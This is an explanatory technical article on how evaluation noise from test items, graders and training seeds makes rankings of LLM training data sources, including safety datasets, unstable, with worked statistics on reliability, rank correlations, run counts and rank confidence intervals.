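# How stable are rankings of training data sources under evaluation noise?

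## What it means to rank data sources

A ranking of training data orders datasets by how much each one improves or harms the model trained on it. Developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it) use such rankings to decide which data to keep, drop or give more weight. The rankings are based on experiments whose results all depend partly on chance. Training the same model twice on the same data, for example, usually gives slightly different test scores. A ranking can therefore reflect real differences between datasets, luck, or both.

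Teams usually rank data sources to make a practical decision. For example, a team has several candidate datasets meant to make its model safer. It measures the effect of each one, sorts the results and wants to drop the dataset at the bottom, so it needs to know whether that dataset is really the worst. Wang and Jia (2022) note in *Data Banzhaf*, a paper on valuing training data, that this kind of filtering depends on the order of the values. A large measurement error does no harm if it leaves the order unchanged, but a very small one does harm if it puts the wrong dataset last.

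### Sources, recipes and utility

A *data source* is a dataset, or a separable part of a training mixture, that a developer can include or leave out as a unit. A *data recipe* is a complete training corpus with its choices of source, filtering and mixing. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 recipes, some of which differ by a single source. The recipes include the public corpus Dolma 1.7 both whole and without its Reddit text, so comparing the models trained on these two versions measures the value of the Reddit text within that corpus.

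*Alignment data* is data meant to shape a model's safety and conduct. Instruction data pairs a request with a good answer, which the model learns to imitate. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes preference data as a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Developers either train the model directly on these pairs or use them to train a reward model, a second model whose scores guide the first model's training. Safety data covers dangerous requests, attempts to trick the model and questions it should decline, and can take either format. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, lists three safety datasets, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, as sources of both instruction and preference prompts. They supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million instruction prompts for the smaller model and about 12,000 of the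 200,000 preference prompts.

To rank sources a team needs a number to rank them by. The *utility* of a set of sources S, written U(S), is the score of a model trained on that set. It depends on the training procedure and on the test as much as on the data, and the choice of test can settle the ranking before anyone has trained anything. The Olmo 3 developers took 100,000 reasoning examples as a base, added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time, and reported each model's results on nine benchmarks. Of the five additions, safety data raised the average least, from 39.2 to 40.9; the best addition raised it to 47.3. But none of the nine benchmarks measures safety. A team ranking on that average would have put its safety data last for failing at a job nobody had given it. (The developers did not do this. They found that each dataset helped on at least one test, and kept some of everything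 they had tried.)

U(S) is also not quite a fixed number. Training starts from random initial weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and usually takes the data in random order. The *training seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing it changes the score. Wang and Jia suggest redefining U(S) as expected performance, the average over all the runs that the training procedure could produce. A team would like to know that average but sees only a few runs. *Evaluation noise* is the variation in a measured score that would appear if the team repeated training and testing on the same data. It includes chance variation from the test items, the grader and the seed.

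### Three ways to score a source

The most direct way to rank data sources is to train on each one alone. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did this with five public preference datasets, keeping the starting model and training settings the same and averaging over 14 tests. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on each of four preference datasets and found that none was best overall. SafeRLHF was best for judging safety, and UltraFeedback was best for judging chat. Such scores measure what a source can do alone, so they are a reasonable guide for a team that will use only one dataset. They are a doubtful guide for a team with a mixture because they don't account for what the other sources already teach.

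A team with a mixture can instead take one source out, retrain, and see what it has lost. With N for the full set of sources, the *leave-one-out value* of source i is

U(N) − U(N without i).

Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report*, ran a leave-one-out experiment on seven instruction datasets, including a safety set, while building a small model for phones. Removing the Tülu 3 and Nemotron Science datasets hurt performance the most, and the developers adjusted their mixture accordingly. The datasets ranged from 30,000 examples in the safety set to 2.8 million in the largest. A leave-one-out value measures a source's contribution at its size in the mixture, so a small source can rank near the bottom even if its individual examples are good.

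Training on each source alone and leave-one-out can disagree completely without any error in either. If two datasets teach the same refusals, each does well alone, but each has a leave-one-out value near zero because the model can still learn the refusals from the other. A team that drops both because of their low values will lose the refusals. More generally, Wang and Jia note that a piece of data loses value when similar data is added to the training set. Semivalues, which average a source's contribution over many possible subsets of the others, are one response. The Olmo 3 procedure falls between the two methods, since it adds each source to a small base instead of removing it from the full mixture, and its results depend on what is in the base.

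Both methods need at least one new training run per source, which takes a lot of compute. Estimating the effect from gradients takes less because it requires no retraining. A gradient gives the direction in which a training example would push the model's weights. If that push would also make harmful answers more likely, the example gets a high score for harm. This is an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much a source or example contributed to a model's behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored examples of bad advice this way to find the ones that do most to make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They then checked the scores by filtering the data and retraining with 12 seeds for each filter (four sets of initial weights, each with three orderings of the data).

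That check matters because a gradient estimate can differ from the leave-one-out value. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that influence functions, the classic gradient estimate, often match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks. Most of the mismatch arose because retraining starts afresh without the example, whereas the influence estimate describes a small local adjustment to a model that has already learned from it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, also warn that adding up the scores of all the documents in a dataset does not give the effect of the dataset as a whole.

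Matlin and colleagues also distinguish the actions that a developer might take based on a score. Removing data changes the model by a finite amount. The effect of reweighting it slightly is given by a derivative, the rate at which the model's score changes as the weight on the data moves from its present value. Replacing the whole mixture involves a third comparison. They write that "an estimate for one action does not license another." For a team that wants to drop one dataset from a mixture and keep the rest, the leave-one-out value describes that action, and the other two kinds of score are at best substitutes.

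### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A team trains a model on a mixture that includes six safety datasets, A to F, and records the percentage of harmful answers the model gives to a fixed set of test prompts. It then removes each dataset in turn and retrains four times with different seeds. If utility is the percentage of answers that are not harmful, a dataset's leave-one-out value is how much the percentage of harmful answers rises when the team removes it.

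| Dataset removed | Rise in harmful answers (percentage points) | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 4.8 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 4.1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| D | 3.7 | 1.0 | 4 |
| E | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5 |
| F | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 |

Dataset A seems to protect the model most, and F is the obvious candidate for dropping.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For an average of independent runs, it equals the run-to-run standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here the four runs for each removal have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the standard error is 2.0/√4 = 1.0 point. To halve it, the team would need sixteen runs per dataset.

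These standard errors leave out the noise in the full-mixture baseline, and for ranking that is correct. All six values subtract from the same U(N), so in the difference between any two of them it cancels: the value of A minus the value of B is just U(N without B) − U(N without A). An unlucky baseline shifts all six figures up or down together and leaves the order alone. (It would not cancel if the team asked whether F does any good at all, since that question compares F's removal with the baseline itself.)

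### Why ranks are more fragile than scores

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from an estimate and its standard error. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the noise is roughly normal and its size is known, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Taking the baseline as fixed, the interval is 2.1 to 6.1 for dataset C and 1.7 to 5.7 for dataset D. These intervals are tolerable measurements of how much each dataset helps, but poor evidence about which helps more.

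*csranks* (2024), which presents software for drawing conclusions about ranks, explains that performance measures are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the ranking. Statisticians know this problem from league tables of public institutions. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) gives the examples of a hospital whose star rating moves because a few outcome measures changed, and of students who choose a school on the basis of noise.

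Noise in the scores affects some ranks more than others. If dataset C's score moves by one standard error while the others stay fixed, C ranks second at 5.1 and fourth at 3.1. The same change leaves A's rank unchanged, because even at 5.0 A is still ahead of B. C's rank is less stable than A's, although their scores are equally precise, because a rank's stability also depends on how close the neighbouring scores are.

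The reason is that a source's rank is one plus the number of sources that beat it, and each comparison is a yes or a no. As D's score rises from 3.7, its rank stays the same until the score passes 4.1, then changes by a full place. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) identifies this discontinuity as the reason simple resampling methods give rank intervals that are too narrow when scores nearly tie. The problem is worse with exact ties. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) assigns every member of a tied group all the ranks the group occupies, because a small change in true performance could produce any of them.

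Suppose the true gap between C and D in the invented example is 0.4 points. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of √2 × 1.0, or about 1.4 points, so the team would find D ahead of C in about 39% of repeats of the whole experiment. For A and F, which are 5.5 points apart with the same noise, the order would reverse in about one repeat in 20,000. The ranks alone don't show that the order of A and F is nearly certain while the order of C and D is not much better than a coin toss.

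To compare two whole rankings, say from two repeats of an experiment, researchers use a rank correlation. Both common versions equal 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and average zero when they are unrelated. *Spearman's ρ* works from the distance each source has moved. If d is the difference between a source's two ranks and n is the number of sources, then, with no ties,

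ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

*Kendall's τ* is the number of pairs of datasets that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If C and D swap places among the six datasets, one of the fifteen pairs reverses, so τ is (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87, while ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Magnusson and colleagues use *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs that a measurement puts in the right order. Without ties, it equals (τ + 1)/2, here 14/15 or 93%. It is easy to interpret because guessing would give 50%.

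Djuhera and colleagues ran the same comparison of preference datasets on two starting models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family.

| Dataset | Average score, Llama | Average score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

Only the bottom two sources, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs, change places between Llama and Qwen, which gives ρ = 0.9 and τ = 0.8. The swap may not be due to chance, even though the two were only 0.28 points apart on Llama. Code-Preference-Pairs is ahead of HelpSteer on Qwen only because of the two coding tests among the fourteen. Without those tests, HelpSteer is narrowly ahead on both models. A rank correlation measures how far two orders differ, but not whether the difference comes from noise, the model or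 the tests.

Researchers also use rank correlations to compare scoring methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of scoring training documents without retraining. These methods were based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or shared words. Agreement between these families of methods was low overall and varied with the task. Two teams with the same data and model could therefore get different rankings by choosing different methods, even without noise.

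A high correlation can also falsely reassure the team with six datasets. Swapping E and F in the ranking gives the same ρ (0.94) and τ (0.87) as swapping C and D. Only the swap of E and F affects the team's decision, because it changes which dataset the team discards.

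## Where evaluation noise comes from and how much of the spread is real

Whether a repeat of the experiment would swap E and F depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences between the datasets. The team observes only the spread of the six scores, which combines the two. To separate them, the team has to know where the noise enters, because the noise from each step shrinks only when the team repeats that step.

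### The layers of noise

One source of noise is the choice of test items. A set of 500 safety prompts is a sample of the prompts the team could have written, and another 500 would give a somewhat different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Even if each model would always repeat the same answers, the second is not reliably better, because the number right in a fresh set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5. Giving every model the same questions makes comparisons much more reliable, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together.

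A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and comply on the next. Wang separates this layer from the choice of questions:

total variance = variance of the expected score between questions + average variance of the answers to a single question.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from the choice of questions. This averaging is worth doing because, when Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, the sampled answers usually contributed more noise than the questions did. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between two models is about 11 points if the developer treats their results as unrelated. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers per problem reduces this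 to between 2 and 4 points.

Grading also adds noise, and in safety tests the grader is often another language model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when such a grader marked the same material repeatedly, 44.7% of the variance in its scores was noise within the same question. Averaging over more calls to the grader reduces that noise but doesn't remove the grader's consistent biases. With one grader and one answer per question, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score to how lenient the grader happens to be. That figure overstates the problem for rankings, because a grader that is equally lenient to every model shifts all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. Leniency distorts a ranking when it differs from one model to another.

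Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured that harm using nine graders and 350,000 judgments. His yardstick is *reliability*, the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. If a single grader marks everything, reliability rises as the test gets longer but levels off at

σ²(systems) / (σ²(systems) + σ²(systems × grader)),

where the last term is the variance of the grader's model-specific leniency. On MT-Bench, a common test of chat, the ceiling was 0.60 when he counted all nine graders and 0.80 when he counted only the six current ones. It rose to 0.99 when the graders picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5. (That method has its own fault: a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.)

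The remaining two layers come from the two stages of training, each of which has its own seed. *Pretraining* produces a base model by teaching it to predict text from a very large corpus. *Post-training*, most commonly fine-tuning, uses the instruction, preference and safety data described earlier to turn the base model into an assistant.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five models per setting on the same data, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. The pretraining seed can matter even more. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) crossed seven pretraining seeds with fourteen fine-tuning seeds and found that the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well the models generalised.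 In a replication with 43 pretraining seeds, it explained 73.6%. The second figure is probably the better estimate because those 43 seeds were a random sample.

It is now easy to see why a longer test cannot cure seed noise. Suppose a developer pretrains p models on each recipe, post-trains each of them q times, and tests all of them on m items with g graders. The noise variance of a recipe's average score is roughly

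P/p + Q/(pq) + I/m + G/g.

P is the variance between pretraining runs, Q the variance between post-training seeds, I the variance that a single item contributes (including the answer sampled for it), and G the variance from model-specific leniency. Only I is divided by the number of items, m, so adding items shrinks the item term toward zero and leaves the other three unchanged. A longer test measures the trained model more exactly, but it cannot remove all the uncertainty about the data, because the same data could have produced a different model.

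A model that gets 80% of 1,000 items right has an item standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 points. If the seeds add a standard deviation of 2 points, the total is 2.4 points. Using ten times as many items reduces the total to 2.04 points, but adding more can't reduce it below 2.

In the invented example, by contrast, the team tested every model on the same prompts with the same grader. Its run-to-run standard deviation of 2.0 therefore includes noise from the seeds and the sampled answers, but none from the other layers, such as the choice of prompts and grader. Wang points out that this is enough only for someone who cares about those particular prompts. Most safety teams care about how models will handle future requests.

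### Reliability and the order of a pair

For data sources, write T for the variance of the true utilities and V for the noise variance of a measured score. Reliability is then

R = T / (T + V).

A team can estimate it from a results table. In the invented example the six scores have a variance of 4.05, and the squared standard error is 1.0. Subtracting leaves about 3.05 for the real differences, so R is 3.05/4.05, or 0.75. (With only six sources this is a rough estimate.)

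R can be converted into a more useful number, the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen pair of sources in the right order. Let D be the true difference in utility between two sources, and let M be the measured difference, which is D plus noise. If the utilities and the noise are both Gaussian, then D and M are Gaussian too, and their correlation is √R. The ranking orders the pair correctly when D and M have the same sign.

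Rescale both to a standard deviation of 1. D then equals √R × M + √(1 − R) × Z, where Z is Gaussian and independent of M. Now plot M and Z as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. M changes sign across one line through the origin and D changes sign across another, and the angle between the lines is arccos √R. The signs disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which take up a fraction arccos(√R)/π of all directions. So the chance of the right order is

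1 − arccos(√R)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π.

The formula gives 50% when R is 0, as it should, 75% when R is 0.5, 85% when R is 0.8 and 90% when R is 0.9. Reaching 95% requires an R of about 0.98. For the invented example the formula gives 83%, so the team should expect two or three of its fifteen pairs to be in the wrong order. The 83% is an average over pairs, so it is too low for the pair A and F and too high for the pair C and D.

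### Small models as a guide to large ones

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to find out how often small experiments rank recipes correctly. They pretrained 1,050 models, covering 25 recipes at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. Below the largest size, they stopped the second and third seeds a quarter of the way through. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points of accuracy for some recipes on most tests. They therefore ranked the recipes by the mean of three full runs at this size, treated that ranking as correct, and checked how well one small model per recipe predicted it. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of recipe pairs correctly.

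In some of the other 20% of pairs, noise put the wrong recipe ahead. In others, the ranking was correct for the small models, but the order reverses at the larger size. Magnusson and colleagues often saw trend lines cross but found it hard to distinguish true crossings from noise.

By the pair-ordering formula, ordering 80% of pairs correctly corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 between the small-model and large-model scores. Noise alone would produce that correlation if no recipe changed places between sizes and the small-model scores had a reliability of 0.65. So would real reversals without any noise, if the true utilities at the two sizes correlated at 0.81. Extra seeds would correct the errors due to noise, but not real reversals, including those caused by a different learning rate. Extrapolating from several sizes could in principle predict a reversal, but none of the eight methods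 that Magnusson and colleagues tried gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size.

Some tests predicted the order of the recipes far better than others. A test can do well because its scores vary little from seed to seed, as with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, or because it gives the recipes widely spread scores, as with the science questions of ARC Easy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) combines these two properties in a signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and noise is the standard deviation of the score over a model's last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), each divided by the mean score. Across tests, the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

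Measuring noise across a run's checkpoints takes no extra training, whereas measuring it across seeds takes a training run for each seed. To test whether checkpoint noise can stand in for seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained more billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights or only in their data order. Tests with noisier checkpoints also tended to have noisier seeds. Checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation between tests in initial-weight noise and 86% of the variation in data-order noise. This makes checkpoint noise good enough for choosing a test but not for putting error bars on a ranking, because correlated quantities need not be equal, and all the checkpoints of one run share the same initial weights and data order.

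The remedies for evaluation noise take little extra compute, and their gains are mostly modest. Averaging the last few checkpoints raised decision accuracy on the 30-test average from 68.9% to 71.3% when models with 60 million parameters predicted how data sources would rank at 1 billion. Scoring the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, instead of marking the answer right or wrong, helped more. It raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7% with 150-million-parameter models, although ranking sources by probability need not give the same order as ranking them by correct answers, which is the order a developer wants. Using 16 of MMLU's subjects also led to better decisions than using the whole exam, so a longer test can be worse if the extra items are poor.

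### When the seed outweighs the data

In fine-tuning, noise can exceed every difference a team cares about. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tried to teach models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they blamed the training data and built five more corpora over several weeks. Eventually they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. On a test of 1,000 questions, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every data effect they had measured, and it undid five conclusions they had already written down.

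One of their comparisons resembles routine work for a data team. They scored each training example for the structure of its reasoning, kept the 15,607 highest-scoring examples, and predicted that this selection would beat a random draw of the same size by more than 2 points. The selection beat the random draw by half a point, 69.5 to 69.0. Training on the whole pool of 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

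Three runs are too few to estimate the noise precisely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The scores don't look very Gaussian either, because two runs agree closely and the third scored much lower, mainly on the logic questions, where it got 35.6 against 56.2 and 54.0. If about one run in three fails like this, a ranking based on single runs will mostly reflect which datasets got a bad seed.

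Some other measurements barely varied across the same seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek essentially all the time, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Reliability therefore depends on the measure as well as the set of models, so the same training runs can support a ranking on one measure but not on another.

A large enough difference in training data can be distinguished from the noise. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of choosing pretraining documents: at random, with an existing filter called DSIR, and with a new filter that keeps documents whose word frequencies resemble those of the target tests. They trained every version with three seeds. For documents from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, the average accuracies on the seven target tests and their standard deviations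 over seeds were:

| Model size (parameters) | Random | DSIR | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion | 59.12 ± 0.41 | 60.15 ± 0.08 | 61.85 ± 0.15 |
| 3.33 billion | 62.80 ± 0.09 | 62.77 ± 0.18 | 64.64 ± 0.21 |

The new filter leads by at least 1.7 points, several times the seed noise. Kim and colleagues also kept the training seed fixed and varied the seed that determines which documents each method draws, and the methods ranked in the same order every time. This is strong evidence that the new filter ranks first. The evidence for the order of random selection and DSIR at the larger size is much weaker, because 0.03 points separate them and another three training seeds could easily reverse it. The new filter's lead is large partly because it was designed to choose documents using the vocabulary of the tests, and few candidate safety datasets will differ so clearly.

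### How the variance splits in safety-trained models

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the data recipe, pretraining run and post-training seed in one experiment. They took the billion-parameter DataDecide models, with three pretraining runs for each of the 25 recipes, and gave each the same safety post-training with two different seeds, which produced 150 models. They then measured each model's average failure rate, the share of its answers to a fixed set of harmful requests that were not refusals.

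The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide because 25 recipes are a small sample. The data probably matters more than either the pretraining run or the post-training seed alone, but this is uncertain.

These shares give the reliability of any design with p pretraining runs per recipe and q post-training seeds per run:

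R = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.32/p + 0.19/(pq)).

We calculated the figures in the next table from the published shares, using the pair-ordering formula and its Gaussian assumptions. To get the ranges, we set the recipe's share to each end of its interval, 12% and 70%, and split the rest between runs and seeds in the same proportion as before.

| Models for each recipe | R | Range of R | Pairs in the right order | Range |
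|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.49 | 0.12 to 0.70 | 75% | 61% to 82% |
| One pretraining run, two post-training seeds | 0.54 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 76% | 62% to 83% |
| Three pretraining runs, two post-training seeds each | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.90 | 84% | 70% to 90% |

A second post-training seed on the same base model gains about one point. Adding post-training seeds reduces only the 19% of the variance that comes from post-training, so even an unlimited number could not raise R above 0.49/0.81, or 0.60. New pretraining runs help much more but take far more compute. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 GPU-hours for a pretraining run and about 30 for a post-training run. A developer with limited compute will be tempted to repeat post-training, even though it contributes less of the noise than pretraining.

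Chang and colleagues also checked directly how often a comparison of one model from each of two recipes gave the same order as the recipes' six-model averages. The order was reversed in 23.4% of comparisons, and in 14.8% of those where the averages were at least 2 points apart. The 23.4% figure is close to the calculated error rate of 25%, but it is probably slightly too low because each average includes the model being compared.

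Estimating a recipe's average failure rate from a single model gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, almost as large as the 3.5-point standard deviation between recipes. Using three pretraining runs per recipe, with one post-training seed each, reduces the standard error to 2.0 points. Reducing it to 1.0 point would take about twelve pretraining runs per recipe.

The variance shares also depend on the grader. The automatic grader put the average failure rate at 53%, when human labels suggested it was nearer 28%. Correcting for this error moved the shares by no more than about two points. But when Chang and colleagues switched to a second automatic grader, the recipe's share fell to 23%, which by the same formula means that a ranking based on one model per recipe would order about 66% of pairs correctly. On harmless requests, where refusing is the failure, the recipe's share was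 only 12% and the pretraining run's was 72%. Ranking these recipes by needless refusals, with one model each, would get about 61% of pairs right.

Fixing the seed does not remove the noise. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and tiny differences in GPU arithmetic were enough to produce different models. On individual requests, these models resembled the original only slightly more than models trained with other seeds did.

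All of this concerns pretraining recipes. A team that ranks safety datasets by post-training one base model has an easier task, because the base model's general strength or weakness is common to all the datasets and cancels, like the baseline in the invented example. But the team can't learn from a single base model whether another would put the datasets in a different order. In a small test, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in the instruction stage with the same number of examples from other public datasets and repeated the post-training on base models from three recipes. They had expected the measured failure rate to rise, but it fell from 49% to 25% on one recipe, from 52% to 36% on another and from 52% to 38% on the third. Drops of 14 to 24 points are far outside the noise, so a few models were enough in this case.

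### How many runs a comparison needs

Before paying for repeats, a team can work out how many it would need. Two choices come first. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference between two sources that are really equal, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, here 90%. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To reach 5% significance, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen nine times in ten, the true gap Δ has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond the threshold, 3.24 in all. Setting Δ equal to 3.24 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

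n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

runs for each source. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used this formula and found that they would need about 11 runs per version to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They could afford neither.

In the invented example σ is 2.0. Suppose that the true gaps equal the measured ones.

| Pair | Gap (points) | Runs needed for each dataset |
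|---|---|---|
| A and F | 5.5 | 3 |
| E and F | 1.3 | 50 |
| A and B | 1.2 | 59 |
| C and D | 0.4 | about 525 |

Because the formula squares the gap, a gap one third the size needs nine times as many runs. For the team's four runs per dataset, the formula gives 4.6 points as the smallest gap the team would detect nine times in ten. Of the fifteen pairs, only A and F are that far apart. The team cannot yet be confident that F is worse than E.

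These counts apply to one pair chosen in advance. A team that compares all fifteen pairs has fifteen chances to mistake noise for a real difference, so it needs a stricter threshold and more runs. Rank intervals address this problem directly. The measured gaps are also poor estimates of the true gaps. With four runs each, the 1.2-point gap between A and B has a standard error of 1.4, so the true gap could be zero, and if it is, no number of runs would establish an order. It is safer to use the formula with the smallest gap that would change the decision.

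An imprecise estimate of σ also makes the required number of runs uncertain. The Greek study's interval for its standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the requirement of 11 runs could be anything from 3 to about 400. A team with several sources can estimate σ much more precisely by pooling across them, provided that the noise is about equally large for each. Six datasets with four runs each give 18 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the noise), compared with two in the Greek study. A pooled estimate of 2.0 then has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.0, and A and B would require between about 33 and 128 runs.

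## Confidence intervals for ranks

Four runs per dataset are too few to show whether E or F is the worst of the six, but they are enough to rule out some orderings. A *rank interval* is the range of ranks that a source could hold, at a stated confidence level. Statisticians developed these intervals for league tables of schools and hospitals.

### League tables of schools, surgeons and clinics

In *League tables and their limitations* (1996), Goldstein and Spiegelhalter analyzed the A-level results (exams that English students take at about 18) of 21,654 students at 325 schools and colleges. They adjusted each school's results for its students' earlier exam grades, because a school that admits strong students will get good results however well it teaches. This changed the order a great deal, with a correlation of only 0.59 between raw and adjusted scores. Even after this adjustment, about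 two thirds of all pairs of schools in a random sample of 75 could not be told apart. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that such a ranking can be used for screening, to pick out a few schools at the extremes for a closer look, but not to judge any one school.

Readers often compare two schools by checking whether their 95% intervals overlap, which is too strict a test for a single pair. If both scores have a standard error of 1.0, the intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.92 points apart, but a gap of 2.77 points (1.96 × √2) is already significant at the 5% level. *Using League Table Rankings in Public Policy Formation* (Goldstein, 2014) therefore recommends drawing the intervals at about 0.7 of their usual length when readers will use them to compare pairs.

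A better statistical model can make a ranking less certain. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at death rates after heart surgery for 17 surgeons in New York. When they estimated each surgeon's rate separately, they could confidently place five surgeons in the top or bottom half of the table. They could place only two when they used a multilevel model, which treats the surgeons as members of one population and moves each estimate towards the average (shrinkage). For Scottish health boards, a multilevel model also made the individual estimates more accurate but the ranks less certain.

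Shrinkage reduces the gaps between estimates by more than it reduces their uncertainty. If the reliability is R and all sources have equal noise, shrinkage multiplies the gaps by R and the standard errors by √R, which is closer to 1. In the invented example R is about 0.75, so the gap between A and F would fall from 5.5 points to 4.1, and each standard error from 1.0 to 0.87. The gap would then be 3.4 times its standard error instead of 3.9 times.

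Rankings like these change a lot from year to year. Critics of the New York table had noticed that 46% of the surgeons moved from one half of the table to the other within one year, and they blamed the method of adjusting for how ill the patients were. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought that so much movement was inevitable when people who perform about equally well are ranked. Similarly, if a data team rewrites the dataset that came last and measures it again, the score will probably rise even if the rewriting achieved nothing, because the dataset came last partly through bad luck.

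Two years later Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, calculated rank intervals for 52 British fertility clinics. The clinics really did differ, with adjusted live birth rates from 4.9% to 23.7% and 18 clinics whose 95% interval excluded the national average. Yet only five clinics could be placed with confidence in the top quarter of the table, and only one in the bottom quarter. That one was King's College Hospital, with a rate of 8.6% from 1,453 treatments. The clinic in last place had treated too few patients to be placed there with confidence. In the middle of the table, even a large clinic's rank was uncertain. Bourne Hall, with 1,315 treatments, ranked 25th from the bottom, with an interval from 15th to 36th. A clinic in Sheffield dropped 22 places from one year to the next when its rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, a change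 that was not statistically significant.

### Simulated rank intervals

Marshall and Spiegelhalter calculated their intervals by simulation, which they illustrate with three clinics. Clinic A has a success rate of 4% (95% interval 3% to 5%), B has 5% (3% to 7%) and C has 6% (3% to 10%). Each estimate and its interval define a normal distribution of plausible true rates. The computer draws one rate from each distribution, say 4.69%, 6.36% and 7.85%, ranks the three draws, and repeats this 10,000 times. Clinic A had the lowest rate in 74% of the repetitions, the middle rate in 17% and the highest in 9%. The 95% interval for a clinic's rank runs from the 250th to the 9,750th of its 10,000 simulated ranks, sorted from lowest to highest.

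The *bootstrap* is a similar method that does not assume a normal distribution. It draws a new sample from the original measurements, with replacement, then recalculates the averages and ranks them.

In the invented example, dataset F's redrawn score exceeds E's in about 18% of the simulation's draws, D's in 1.2% and C's in 0.5%. F therefore ranks last in about four out of five draws and fifth in nearly all the rest, which gives it a narrow 95% interval of 5 to 6. A team with this interval would feel fairly safe dropping F.

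### Why simulation fails when sources nearly tie

Suppose instead that the differences in quality between the six datasets are far too small to measure. One dataset will still come last, and with a standard error of 1.0, the highest and lowest scores will be 2.5 points apart on average by chance alone. The simulation redraws each dataset's score around its measured value, so every draw includes this chance gap as if it were a real difference. Typically, the lowest-scoring dataset reaches first place in only about 1% of the draws, and its 95% interval excludes rank 1. But the dataset that is truly best, by a tiny margin, will come last in one experiment out of six, so its interval will miss its true rank far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

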